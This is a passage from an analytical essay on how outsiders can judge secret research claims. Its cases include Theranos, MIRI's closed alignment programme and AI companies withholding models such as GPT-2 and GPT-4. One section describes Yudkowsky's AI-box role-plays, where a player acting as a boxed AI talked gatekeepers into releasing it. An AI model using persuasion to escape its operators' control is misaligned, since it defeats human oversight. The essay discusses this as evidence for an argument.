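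That October, John Carreyrou of *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Theranos was running most of its tests on ordinary machines made by other companies, and that some employees doubted the accuracy of its own device. In 2016 the company voided two years of results from that device. A jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors in 2022. Ioannidis could see the problem without inside knowledge, because a company with a working test could have compared it with standard tests and published the results without explaining how the device worked.

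Dennis Montgomery, a software developer, told American officials in 2003 that he could decode messages to terrorists hidden in Al Jazeera's television broadcasts. The CIA took his results seriously, and that December they contributed to the cancellation of several transatlantic flights. French officials, whose national airline had lost flights, had the broadcasts examined, and the examiners concluded that the pictures had no room for the messages Montgomery described. The journalists Aram Roston, James Risen and Eric Lichtblau later pieced together what had happened.

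Montgomery denied having deceived anyone and sued Risen for libel. The suit failed because he never produced the software or any other evidence that it worked. Secrecy had protected the claim at each stage. Few officials were allowed to know about the decoding, so few could question it. When Montgomery fell out with a former business partner, the government invoked state secrets to limit what could be disclosed in court. But the broadcasts were public, so anyone who had been told what to look for could have checked them.

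### Two cases from the AI-risk community

Yudkowsky told his readers about timeless decision theory some time before he wrote it up. The theory concerns puzzles such as Newcomb's problem, in which you can take either a closed box alone or both it and an open box containing $1,000. A very accurate predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it expects you to take only that box, and nothing if it expects you to take both. Under the standard theory that considers only what your choice causes, you should take both, since the money is already in place. People who do so usually end up with $1,000. In 2008 Yudkowsky wrote that he had a theory under which a rational agent takes only the closed box, but that explaining it would take a great deal of work.

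Yudkowsky outlined the theory on LessWrong in August 2009 and published a paper of more than a hundred pages in 2010. The theory tells an agent to choose as if it were determining the output of the computation it carries out, including wherever a predictor has run the same computation. His publications showed that he had a theory, but not that it was correct. Yudkowsky and Soares have since replaced it with functional decision theory, to which several philosophers have published objections. An outsider in 2008 who expected a serious but disputable idea would have been about right. Yudkowsky had never called the theory dangerous, so the delay in publishing it gave outsiders no evidence about hazards.

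The AI-box role-plays are still partly secret. In 2002 Yudkowsky was arguing with people who thought a superintelligent AI would be safe if its operators refused to let it out of a sealed computer. He offered to play the AI in a typed conversation lasting at least two hours, against a "gatekeeper" who only had to keep refusing to let him out. The rules forbade him to offer real money or favours. The first two gatekeepers let him out and confirmed it publicly, but the players had agreed not to reveal what was said. He later played three more games for higher stakes, winning one and losing two.

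He kept the transcripts private because he thought readers would pick out the argument that worked and decide it would never have worked on them. The results are well supported, since the losers had no obvious motive to invent their defeats. But nobody can tell whether his winning argument would persuade most people or only suited those opponents, who came from a small community with unusual interests. Other people have since played the game and reported both wins and losses. Together, the games are decent evidence that a determined gatekeeper can change his mind, but they can't be used to estimate reliably how often one would.

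### Signs that outsiders could see

| Case | What the holder gained by being believed | What outsiders could check at the time | What emerged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCHQ's public-key methods | Almost nothing | Nothing | Real and correct |
| DES design | Use of the cipher | The whole cipher | Real, and a stronger cipher |
| Fission papers | Nothing | The gap in the journals | Real and important |
| NIST curve seeds | Use of the curves | The curves and seeds | No sign of a backdoor |
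| *Reynolds* report | Victory in court | Nothing | No secret equipment described |
| Theranos | Investment and customers | Individual test results | Did not work as claimed |
| Montgomery's software | Government contracts | The broadcasts, if told what to look for | No evidence that it worked |
| Type H toxin | Scientific credit | Laboratory results without the sequence | Real but overstated |
| Timeless decision theory | Standing among readers | Nothing, then an outline | Real, correctness disputed |
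| AI-box role-plays | Support for an argument | Who won | Method still private |

In *Reynolds* and the Theranos and Montgomery cases, the holder of the secret had a lot to gain, and nobody independent examined the crucial part until late. GCHQ and the fission physicists couldn't be checked either, but they asked outsiders for nothing. IBM and the NSA wanted people to trust their cryptography, and they published enough for anyone to attack it. So outsiders have most reason to be suspicious when someone asks for money, a legal ruling or a change of policy but won't allow even a private check. Timeless decision theory is an exception. Yudkowsky gained some standing from it before anyone could examine it, and it turned out to exist, though he had much less to gain than Holmes did.

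Other signs did not help show whether a claim was true. IBM and the Air Force both appealed to national security, but only IBM was protecting something powerful. Theranos had a more distinguished board than most honest companies. Even an insider's sincere testimony misled people about the NIST seeds.

These signs would probably do worse on new cases. Features that separate ten cases are easy to find once the outcomes are known, and some entries in the table could have been classified differently. Someone who thought in 1980 that IBM had profited from an unexplained design might have grouped DES with *Reynolds*.

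### Why the cases give no base rate

The proportion of these claims that proved true is not a reliable prior for judging new ones, because the cases include only secrets that came out and that people remembered. Ellis wrote that cryptographers normally reveal a secret only once it is clear that further secrecy would bring no benefit, so the most valuable discoveries are the most likely to be missing. Most bluffs are missing too, because there is no research behind them to declassify. Theranos became famous because investors lost fortunes and prosecutors went to court, but a small laboratory that hinted at a breakthrough and then closed would have left nothing to report.

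An invented example shows how badly this can distort the count. Suppose that organisations have made 1,000 secret claims, of which 200 are real. If 30 per cent of the real ones eventually come out but only 5 per cent of the empty ones are ever exposed, historians will know of 60 real secrets and 40 empty ones. They will conclude that most secret claims are real, although four in five are not. If the two rates are the other way round, they will know of 10 real secrets and 240 empty ones and conclude that hardly any are real. In general,

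$$\text{odds in the record} = \text{true odds} \times \frac{\text{rate at which real secrets surface}}{\text{rate at which empty ones surface}}$$

and nobody knows the fraction on the right. It also varies between fields. Governments have declassification rules and historians who use them, while a failed start-up may simply delete its files.

Several of the real secrets were kept without anyone publicly claiming to have them. GCHQ did not announce in 1973 that it had a discovery it could not share, and neither did Turner in 1940. These cases show that important research can stay secret for years, but not how often people who announce important secret research really have it, which is what an outsider needs to know. Most of the claims that were made publicly turned out to be empty, overstated or disputed, but such claims are also the ones that attract journalists and lawyers.

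To calculate a proper base rate, someone would have to list claims as they are made, before the outcomes are known, and follow every one. Ioannidis and two colleagues took a step toward this in 2019 by examining health start-ups worth more than $1 billion, chosen for their value rather than their later success or failure. Many had published very little peer-reviewed research. Because publishing little was common among such companies, Theranos's lack of papers could not by itself have identified it as a fraud. The study did not establish how many of the other companies' products worked. A list of secret technical claims would also lack outcomes for years, since entries such as the cryptographic weaknesses reported in December 2026 would have to stay marked as unresolved.

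## MIRI's closed research programme and the argument for it

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) kept reporting on the progress of its secret research programme, so outsiders can follow it from its announcement to its end. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the institute in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. MIRI recalls in a later strategy update that they wanted to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky decided this was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment, the problem of getting such an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend.

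From 2013 MIRI concentrated on agent foundations, mathematical theories of how an ideal reasoner should think and decide. In 2017 it started a second programme that needed more engineering, and in November 2018 it announced that it would keep most of its results private.

### What the announcement disclosed

The boldest aim was to find an alternative to gradient descent, the method that trains nearly all modern AI systems. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a network to reduce its errors, and usually nobody can say in detail how the finished network works. MIRI wanted methods that were as widely useful but that people could understand and direct from the start. It also hoped to build parts of a thinking system whose workings a person could recognise as thinking, without returning to the hand-written rules of early AI. Another aim was to run experiments on deeper alignment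 problems than anyone had yet put into software.

Nate Soares, who ran the institute, added practical details to attract programmers. MIRI wrote much of its code in Haskell, a programming language closely tied to mathematics, and often thought about the code in terms of type theory, which classifies the objects a program handles so that a computer can catch mistakes before the program runs. It wanted people as capable as Google's best programmers, who had to work in Berkeley but didn't need a doctorate or any research experience.

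An outsider could tell from this what sort of work MIRI was doing but not whether it was any good. Soares warned that the evidence of progress was mostly abstract arguments, with little support from working demonstrations. He mentioned one definite result, a solution to the original "tiling agents" problem, which asks how an AI can rely on a successor whose reasoning is at least as powerful as its own. He said a paper on it would be out "soon. Or, at least, eventually".

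The policy allowed exceptions. Evan Hubinger, who joined the staff in 2019, wrote in *What I’ll be doing at MIRI* that he and the institute had agreed to exempt his research. Soares thought that if everyone on a project considered it obviously fit for publication, they should publish it without any bureaucracy. Some work still came out, but MIRI (2020) cautioned that it was "unrepresentative of our research as a whole". Donors therefore had little basis for judging the unpublished research by the published work.

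### The argument for secrecy

Soares said he was describing his view of the decision, and did not expect to convince every rational person. His argument starts with the claim that research meant to make AI safe could also make it more powerful. MIRI illustrated this with two pieces of mathematics. Interval arithmetic gives a lower and an upper bound for each answer instead of one rounded number. It reveals errors but makes no calculation faster, so publishing it would not help anyone build a more powerful machine. Probability theory alone cannot recognise a cat in a photograph, but the researchers who developed machine learning relied on it throughout.

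MIRI should spread a theory of alignment as widely as possible if it turns out like interval arithmetic, but publishing one that turns out like probability theory might hasten an AI that nobody can control. The comparison shows that alignment research could be dangerous, but not how likely that is. Soares conceded that the danger would be smaller if existing deep learning was already close to human-level AI, because MIRI's ideas would then arrive too late to influence how people built it. The staff disagreed about how close it was, and he did not want a policy that was safe only if human-level AI was near.

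MIRI also argued that nobody can predict which other ideas an insight will lead to, perhaps five or ten years later. On its own, this supports neither secrecy nor openness, because the benefits of publishing are just as hard to foresee. But a group cannot take back a result once it has published it, so Soares wanted MIRI to wait and decide later which findings to develop and whether to share them with everyone or only with groups it trusted. He admitted that waiting would give other people less time to build on a result and that they might waste effort rediscovering it.

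MIRI also argued that secrecy would help its researchers think. Several had noticed that they shied away from ideas whose consequences they had not yet thought through. MIRI tried closed retreats and closed rooms, where everyone knew that no idea would be shared outside the group without a tedious process and the whole group's support. People said they thought more freely there and brainstormed more widely. Under the new policy, a researcher could tell colleagues about an idea at once and consider its dangers before telling anyone else.

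The evidence for this is researchers' own impressions, and a retreat may help for reasons other than privacy. MIRI later observed that small research retreats often lead to unusually productive conversations, and attributed much of this to their novelty and fixed length. Even if privacy did help, researchers need it mainly while they are having ideas. They could think in private for a year and then publish whatever seemed safe.

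Some readers found the point about private thinking persuasive. *On MIRI's new research directions* (Bensinger, 2018) shared the announcement on LessWrong, where David Manheim replied that biosecurity researchers face the same difficulty, because discussing how to prevent an attack may give somebody the idea for one. Ben Pace quoted the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck on how three years of working alone, from 1945 to 1948, had taught him to trust his own judgment. Grothendieck's story also shows a drawback of isolation, since he spent part of those years reinventing a theory of measure that Henri Lebesgue had published more than 40 years earlier.

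Finally, MIRI thought that its early work would help few outsiders. Machine learning engineers had no use for its theory of logical induction, and Soares kept meeting people who had read MIRI's papers and misunderstood why MIRI had written them. This is a good reason not to spend months polishing papers, but a weaker reason to hide rough notes, which take little effort to post.

The claim that hardly anyone can understand the research well enough to use it for safety also fits poorly with the fear that publishing it would speed up AI. If the claim is true, hardly anyone can use the research to build more powerful AI either. MIRI could reply that AI companies have far more people and money to exploit a half-formed idea than safety researchers do.

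### The costs MIRI expected

MIRI listed five drawbacks of its policy. It would find it harder to recruit and assess researchers, since it would have fewer chances to try working with them. It would do less to speed up other people's research, get less criticism and advice from scientists elsewhere, and have more trouble raising money. Keeping secrets would also be a social and practical burden.

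Soares expected these drawbacks to be substantial. He hoped to offset the harm to recruitment, partly through workshops that introduced programmers to AI risk, and he was not very worried about slowing other groups down. He thought MIRI would probably have to accept the other drawbacks in full. He said it could do so because money had become less scarce and because it no longer saw public outreach as its particular strength.

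Unlike the other disadvantages of secrecy, losing outside criticism affects whether the research is right. A group can usually tell when slow recruiting or a lack of money is slowing its progress, but if it gets too little criticism, it may be making a mistake without knowing it.

### Openness and the unilateralist's curse

Nick Bostrom had weighed the wider case for openness in a 2017 paper on AI development. He thought sharing AI research would mostly do good in the short term, because more people could use it. But he worried about the period when someone is close to building very advanced AI. If everybody shares their science and code, the leading projects will be nearly level, and a project with only a small lead cannot pause for safety work without losing the race.

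Bostrom judged openness about safety techniques much more favourably, because a rival that copies a safety technique makes everyone safer. On that view, a safety institute should be among the last to stop publishing. MIRI's policy makes sense only if its safety research is hard to separate from research that makes AI more powerful. The argument for the policy therefore depends mostly on the comparison with probability theory.

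In 2016 Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described another reason for caution, which they called the unilateralist's curse. Suppose several well-meaning people can each take some action alone, and each makes an independent estimate of whether it would do good. If the action is in fact harmful, it still happens as soon as one person overestimates its value. With $n$ people, each of whom has a probability $p$ of making that mistake, the chance that somebody acts is

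$$1-(1-p)^n$$

Suppose ten laboratories hold the same dangerous result and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly thinking it safe to publish. The chance that at least one publishes is about 40 per cent. If the laboratories share the same information and prejudices, their mistakes will tend to coincide and the figure will be closer to 5 per cent. Bostrom and his colleagues recommended that people in this position give weight to what the others think.

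The unilateralist's curse gives MIRI little reason to hide results that no other group has, because no other group could release them. It is more relevant after publication, when each reader decides separately whether to use an idea to build more powerful AI, and one reader's bad judgment may be enough to cause harm.

But by the same arithmetic, a rule that stops one reckless person from releasing dangerous work also lets one overly nervous person keep harmless work secret. If ten researchers must all agree to release a harmless result, and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of objecting for no good reason, there is about a 40 per cent chance that it stays secret.

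### Errors, duplicated work and newcomers

Readers who saw only the announcement still found things to question. John Maxwell, in a reply to Bensinger, noticed that MIRI used "optimization" both for finding the highest or lowest value of a mathematical function and for an agent changing the world to suit its preferences. He thought the two had little in common and that conflating them was causing confusion. Charlie Steiner doubted that any replacement for neural networks could be simple, because a program that recognises cats will be complicated however someone builds it. MIRI may have had good answers to both. But people who could read the research itself, rather than a few paragraphs about it, might have found more serious problems.

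Other researchers also risked repeating work that MIRI had already done. A doctoral student planning a dissertation on limiting the impact of AI systems replied that it would be frustrating to duplicate MIRI's secret insights, though the student understood the policy and thought it might be beneficial.

Duplication can be useful when people can compare the results. Maxwell cited a NASA practice in which three teams independently write the same software and the finished system follows the majority when the versions disagree. Several safety teams could similarly catch one another's mistakes. Under MIRI's policy, an outside team that repeated MIRI's work would never learn that it had reached a different answer.

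Donald Hobson argued that if advanced AI is some way off, many of the people who will make the important discoveries are still students, and they prepare by reading what MIRI has published. He suggested that MIRI post even rough scraps once it understood a subject well enough to be confident that the scraps were safe to publish. Pace supported the policy overall because MIRI had chosen to concentrate on research, but he called it "a very bad strategy" for building a field.

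### Secrecy between colleagues

MIRI was already keeping secrets from its own staff before 2018. Jessica Taylor, a researcher there from 2015 to 2017, wrote on LessWrong in October 2021 that many of her colleagues had worked on secret projects that she learned almost nothing about. Managers told researchers not to ask one another what they were doing, because a colleague with a secret project would then have to reveal that it existed. Researchers were supposed to describe their work to an executive, who could put people with similar projects in touch.

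Taylor also said that people had discouraged her from publishing a blog post about when advanced AI might arrive, because they thought discussing the question openly could make it arrive sooner. She linked her mental breakdown in 2017 to this atmosphere, in which people feared that ordinary writing could help destroy the world.

Hundreds of comments followed. One reader pointed out that people who do classified work for governments work under stricter rules and may not even admit that some projects exist. The reader added that much depends on how an organisation applies such rules. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander argued that a social circle outside MIRI had more to do with the breakdown than MIRI did, though he later qualified this.

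The dispute about what caused Taylor's illness does not affect what she reported about the rules. If colleagues could not ask about one another's projects, very few people could catch a mistake, and an outsider who trusted "MIRI's researchers" to check the work was trusting only a handful of them. Taylor left before the 2018 policy, which Soares presented partly as a way to let colleagues share ideas more freely, so her account cannot establish how much they shared afterwards.

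### Conjecture's alternative

Conjecture, a London alignment company founded in 2022, designed its secrecy differently. That July it published its internal rules on information hazards, meaning mainly knowledge that could speed up the development of very powerful AI. Staff had to label every project secret, private or public. Only selected individuals could know about a secret project, and only selected groups about a private one. Staff could discuss public projects with anyone, using their discretion. Those who were unsure could ask the project's leader or a coordinator appointed for the purpose.

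MIRI kept research private by default, so hidden work could be dangerous, unfinished or not worth writing up. Conjecture's rules required someone to choose a label, so a "secret" label is better evidence of what that person thought of the project. Employees also knew from the rules who else was allowed to know, which might have spared them some of the uncertainty that Taylor described.

Outsiders gain less, because they can read the rules but not the list of projects. Conjecture is also a business and may have commercial reasons to hide its work. It could help outsiders by publishing the number of projects under each label. If two projects in 40 were marked secret, an outsider could infer that Conjecture reserved the label for unusual projects, whereas 38 in 40 would suggest that it was generally cautious.

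### How donors judged work they could not read

Donors to MIRI had to decide whether to fund research they could not see. An investor who writes under a pseudonym reviewed AI safety organisations for other donors every year from 2016 to 2021, comparing what each group produced with what it spent. In 2018 the reviewer found that MIRI had published almost nothing. The reviewer thought that funding people who claim to have important secrets would attract charlatans, but that refusing to fund them would push honest researchers into revealing dangerous ideas for money.

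The reviewer thought MIRI might be silent because it had produced nothing fit to publish, because its staff enjoyed believing they had exciting secrets, or because they were doing something wrong and hoped not to get caught. The reviewer also worried that hiding the best research would make the field look unproductive. A commenter found it funny that the reviewer complained in one breath that MIRI might have no good research and in the next that it was hiding good research. But a donor who doesn't know which is true can reasonably worry about both.

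After giving to MIRI for many years, the reviewer stopped, citing its lack of disclosure and its large budget and reserves, and gave instead to a university group whose papers were public. In 2019 the reviewer again decided not to give to MIRI. In 2020 the reviewer judged that MIRI's people and the little they released were good, but that this could not justify funding a large organisation for years without tangible evidence.

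As one remedy, the reviewer proposed that large donors read the secret work and vouch for it to small ones. Open Philanthropy, the foundation that was MIRI's largest funder, had done something similar while the research was still public and outside experts could read it. In 2016 it asked such experts to assess several of MIRI's papers. Its impression was that the papers amounted to what a bright but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years, and it gave $500,000. In 2017 an outstanding machine learning researcher's praise for the work on logical induction helped change the foundation's mind, and it gave $3.75 million over three years.

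For its next grant, the foundation averaged the judgments of a committee of its own staff and trusted outside advisers who knew the organisations concerned. MIRI first announced the award as $2,112,500 over two years, and Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) gives a later figure of $2,652,500. Open Philanthropy also used the committee's judgments to set the size of a $7,703,750 grant in 2020. Averaging reduces the effect of one member's whims but does much less to correct a mistake that all the members share, and people who move in the same circles as a research group may well share its optimism.

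MIRI also kept its small donors, at least in number. *Our 2018 Fundraiser Review* (MIRI, 2019) reports $951,817 from 348 donors in a five-week campaign that began days after the announcement. MIRI (2018) had set a main target of $500,000 and a higher one of $1.2 million. A year earlier, before the policy, MIRI had raised $2,504,625 from 358 donors. The number of donors fell by 3 per cent and the money by 62 per cent.

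At least part of the fall had causes other than secrecy. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave $763,970 in 2017, and excluding that gift the fall is 45 per cent. Cryptocurrency prices had also fallen sharply by the end of 2018, and only about 6 per cent of that year's money came from people who held cryptocurrency. On the other hand, matching schemes supplied about 37 per cent of the 2018 total, so some people may have given to claim a match despite doubts about the research. The totals are consistent with secrecy having a large effect on donations or none.

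By 2020 the small donors mattered less. MIRI reported receiving $4.38 million that year from Open Philanthropy, $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (another large supporter of work on AI risk), and about $1.1 million from everyone else. Open Philanthropy was providing more than two thirds of the money, so one committee's opinions largely determined whether the closed research could continue.

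### How the programme ended

In 2018 Soares wrote that nobody working on the new research expected it to die soon. A year later, MIRI had nearly doubled its research team, which was about to reach 20 people, and was seeking another $1 million (MIRI 2019). Soares reported "steady progress" but said it had been slower than he expected. He described how he and his colleagues would stare at a problem for hours until they saw they had been thinking about it wrongly, or would realise that order theory, a branch of mathematics, was the right tool for three problems that had looked unrelated. He was disappointed not to have more exciting results already, but expected some "reasonably soon".

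The pseudonymous reviewer gave this report little weight because differences in how organisations rate their own progress mostly reflect how keen they are to promote themselves. That reasoning is often sensible, but an admission of disappointment in a fundraising appeal goes against the author's interest, and this one proved a better guide than the optimism around it.

In December 2020 MIRI announced that it had made limited progress. Soares wrote that the project that had excited him most, the search for a practical alternative to gradient descent, had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He could not say whether they had carried it out badly, the subject was too hard or the underlying theory was wrong. They also thought that advanced AI might arrive too soon for such slow research to be useful. Some staff left, some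 looked for new projects, and others tried to rescue the old one.

MIRI expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, above its central estimate of $6.8 million, largely because it had moved staff out of Berkeley during the pandemic. Adding about $3.5 million for 2018 and $6 million for 2019 gives roughly $17 million over three years. MIRI did not say how much the failed project cost, but it was less than this total, which covers all of the institute's work, including its public research and workshops.

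For the next two years MIRI looked for better plans, supported its older research on a smaller scale and wrote at length about why it thought the situation was desperate. In 2023, after the success of ChatGPT and a surge of public interest in the dangers of AI, it put policy and communications ahead of research under a new chief executive, Malo Bourgon. This reversed its decision five years earlier to give up outreach and concentrate on private research. MIRI's main aim became an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, and it described candid public communication as a good default.

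Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI staff member, disagreed in a footnote. She wrote that research was still MIRI's greater strength in the longer run, and that MIRI should produce technical work to support regulation.

Donors responded well after MIRI became more public. *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* describes MIRI's first campaign since 2019, which raised $3,409,437 including matching funds. This was 56 per cent of its $6 million goal but the best result in its history. Interest in AI had also grown enormously by then, so the total is weak evidence of how secrecy had affected donations.

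### Sincerity, correctness and danger

MIRI's conduct is good evidence that it was sincere. It hired people for the secret programme, spent millions of dollars and then said publicly that its favourite project had failed. A bluffer could have kept reporting steady progress, and no outsider could have contradicted it. Suppose a sincere group whose project had failed would admit it half the time, and a bluffing group one time in ten. The admission then multiplies the odds of sincerity by five. If the invented laboratory made such an admission, an outsider who thought it 80 per cent likely to be sincere after it refused to share its work would raise that figure to 95 per cent.

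MIRI was under some pressure to make the admission, because departing staff might have talked. But it did so in a winter when it was running no fundraiser, and it told donors that it would wait to make its case until its plans were more solid. A group that wanted only money would probably have told donors something else.

Even the people with full access to the research were too optimistic. In 2018 they did not expect it to end soon, and in 2019 their leader expected exciting results before long. An outsider who trusted them because they were honest and well informed would have been wrong about the main project's outcome. The reviewer who gave the secret research almost no credit had little to revise when it failed. But it would be wrong to give all secret research no credit, since that rule would have dismissed GCHQ's public-key methods.

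It is harder to say whether the research was correct. A programme can fail to reach its goal and still produce true theorems and useful software. Other mathematicians could check the solution to the tiling agents problem if they had the proof. They could also look for the cause of the programme's failure, which Soares was unable to identify. If the theory was flawed, a critic might have seen the flaw in 2018 and saved the institute two years, but outside criticism might have changed little if the subject was simply too hard.

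The outcome is even weaker evidence about whether the research was dangerous, because an idea can be useless for making AI safe and still help somebody make it more powerful. It seems less likely that MIRI had a practical breakthrough of that kind, since its researchers got so few concrete results from the work. AI companies have since made very rapid progress with gradient descent, the method MIRI hoped to replace, so they did not need its alternative. But some part of the research might still have helped them go faster.

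The continuing silence does not suggest that the research is dangerous either, since the notes of an abandoned project stay private unless someone makes the effort to release them. The pseudonymous reviewer knew of work that the institute had decided to withhold in 2010 and never released, and suspected that everyone there might have forgotten it.

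## AI companies that withhold models and methods

MIRI had nothing to sell, so people who doubted its reasons for secrecy mostly suspected failure or vanity. A company that sells AI has more obvious reasons to keep quiet. Rivals can copy a training method once it is public, and authors can sue if they find their work in the training data. A company that calls a model too dangerous to release also gets newspapers to report how powerful the model is. An executive may sincerely fear that criminals will misuse a model, but withholding it can also serve all these interests. The executive may not know which motive decided it.

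A company's safety reason for withholding a model or method can be sincere and still be weak evidence of danger. If the company also hides most of its harmless methods from rivals, outsiders can infer as little from its secrecy as they could from the secrecy of a laboratory that withholds nearly everything out of caution. Outsiders learn more when safety and commercial motives conflict, for instance when a company refuses to sell something that customers want, or hides facts that could harm only itself.

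### OpenAI's charter and GPT-2

OpenAI's founders expected almost from the start that it would become less open. In January 2016, a few weeks after they announced it as a nonprofit, Ilya Sutskever emailed Elon Musk and other co-founders. He worried that sharing everything could help someone unscrupulous build an unsafe AI, and thought OpenAI should share less as it got closer to building advanced AI. In the meantime he favoured openness, partly because it helped with recruitment, and secrecy would later serve OpenAI's interests too. Because the email was private, it is decent evidence that the safety motive was sincere, although OpenAI chose to release it in 2024 during a dispute with Musk.

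OpenAI wrote in its April 2018 charter that it published most of its research but expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce its publishing in future. It did not mention competition as a reason.

The company first acted on this in February 2019 with GPT-2, a model that continues a given text by repeatedly predicting the next word. OpenAI withheld the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), along with the training data and code. It released a paper and a version of the model less than a tenth of the size. It feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others and produce spam, but admitted it wasn't sure the decision was right.

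Many researchers objected. Some accused OpenAI of frightening the public for attention, since journalists had seen the model at work while academics could not test it. Others pointed out that the model was larger than OpenAI's previous one but had much the same design, so any group with enough money could copy it. OpenAI replied that a delay would give people time to study the risks. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November.

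The critics were right that others could copy GPT-2. In August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two computer scientists from Brown University, released their own model of the same size, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI said it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich who later co-founded Conjecture, also built a version but decided not to release it after talking to OpenAI and others. His model turned out to be weaker than the original. OpenAI's delay therefore depended partly on other people choosing not to release their copies, and it effectively ended when Gokaslan and Cohen released theirs.

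OpenAI also looked for misuse and reported in November that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". In a survey by its partners at Cornell University, people gave the full model's writing a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version already public, so releasing the full model added little risk from more believable text. But researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda.

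The lack of observed misuse could mean that the fear was groundless, that the delay worked, or that nobody noticed the misuse. The first explanation became more plausible after November, when anyone could use the full model and no flood of GPT-2 propaganda followed. OpenAI correctly foresaw a problem that better models would cause a few years later, but overestimated how much of it GPT-2 could cause.

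The release makes it unlikely that OpenAI had withheld the model mainly to keep it from rivals, but publicity could still have been a motive. OpenAI set up a profit-making arm in March 2019 and received a $1 billion investment from Microsoft in July, though it is unclear how much the publicity contributed to either.

### GPT-4

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, in March 2023, left out the model's size, hardware, data and training method. The company cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more pressing reason for the moment and that safety would become more important. He also said OpenAI had been wrong to share its research so openly.

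James Vincent, who interviewed Sutskever, suggested legal liability as another possible reason for the secrecy. Language models learn from huge collections of text, much of it copyrighted, and a company that lists its sources gives copyright owners evidence. Sutskever did not accept this explanation and said that training data was a form of technology. The New York Times sued OpenAI over the use of its articles in December 2023.

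Critics such as Ben Schmidt of the AI company Nomic complained that nobody could judge where GPT-4 would be biased or unreliable without knowing its training data. OpenAI could answer that the same details would help less careful developers catch up. It had spent about half a year on safety work after training the model and asked more than 50 outside experts to look for dangers. It said it planned to show technical details to other outside parties who could advise it on how to weigh secrecy against the scientific value of openness.

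Outsiders could test GPT-4's ability themselves, because subscribers could use the model on the day OpenAI announced it. The only claim they had to take on trust was that describing the method would be dangerous. Sutskever gave them a good reason to give that claim less weight when he volunteered that competition, a less flattering motive, mattered more. Sixteen months after the announcement, Meta released a model with similar test scores and a long account of its training, and from then on secrecy about GPT-4 could not have prevented much harm.

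### Google DeepMind and Safe Superintelligence

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, had made it harder for its scientists to publish. Seven current and former researchers told the newspaper that strategically valuable papers on generative AI had to wait six months before release, and that researchers had to persuade several colleagues that a paper deserved to be published. One of the seven said they could not imagine the company now publishing the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Google researchers had described it openly in 2017, and OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT, so Google's managers had recently seen a competitor benefit from research their company had published.

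Competition explains a fixed delay better than safety does. A six-month lead is very valuable in a fast-moving market, but a dangerous idea is usually just as dangerous six months later, unless somebody uses the time to protect what it threatens. The researchers also said that DeepMind had stopped a paper that compared its own Gemini model unfavourably with GPT-4. Safety can hardly explain that decision, since users would benefit from knowing a product's weaknesses.

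They described another blocked paper, about flaws in ChatGPT, which managers feared would look like an attack on a rival. A person close to DeepMind disputed this, saying that it routinely published work on security flaws after warning those affected. The company said that its new rules still let its teams publish, and it still released hundreds of papers a year. Readers of those papers cannot tell which findings are missing, so they have reason to be a little more doubtful of comparisons that favour Google's models.

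Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 after leaving OpenAI. Its founders said it would make one product, a safe AI far more capable than people, and sell nothing until it was finished. By April 2025, investors had reportedly valued the company at $32 billion, though it had no product and had published no research. In an interview that November, Sutskever said he had opinions about why people learn from so few examples but could not discuss them freely.

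The founders argued that a company with nothing to sell would face no commercial pressure to neglect safety. A sceptic can answer that it also has no customers to notice if the research is failing. The valuation doesn't show whether the research is succeeding. Few investors could judge the ideas, but Sutskever's record gave them a reason to invest anyway, as he had helped create some of the most influential neural networks of the previous decade. Investors also didn't need to think that success was likely. If success would make the company worth $1 trillion, a 3.2 per cent chance of it justifies a price of $32 billion.

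### Secrecy about harmless facts

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition of the index, scored 13 companies on whether they disclosed 100 kinds of information about their main models, from the sources of the training data to the largest government contracts. The average score was 40.69. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's three years, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14.

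The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024. It has fallen since, partly because the researchers changed how they measured it. They changed the indicators, raised the standard for some of them and added four companies with low scores. Without those four, the 2025 average is about 49, which halves the fall. Some companies clearly did become less open. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* reports that Meta dropped from 60 to 31, and Wan and colleagues found that AI21 Labs, which in 2024 disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training, no longer did so. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30 per cent of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74 per cent.

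Companies were most secretive about their training data, their computing power, and the use and effects of their models. Safety could justify hiding some of this, since details of computing and data could help a reckless developer. It is much harder to see how anyone could do harm by knowing how much water a data centre used. Companies must withhold such facts for other reasons, such as embarrassment, lawsuits, habit or the effort of compiling them. If a company withholds them, outsiders have reason to think it would have hidden its methods too, whether or not they were dangerous.

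Companies that mainly sell to businesses scored much better than those that sell to consumers, perhaps because business customers ask more questions before they buy. But IBM also has less to hide from rivals and criminals, because it does not compete to build the most powerful models. Five of the companies that do compete at that level, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but have no incentive to earn a high one.

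### Claude Mythos Preview

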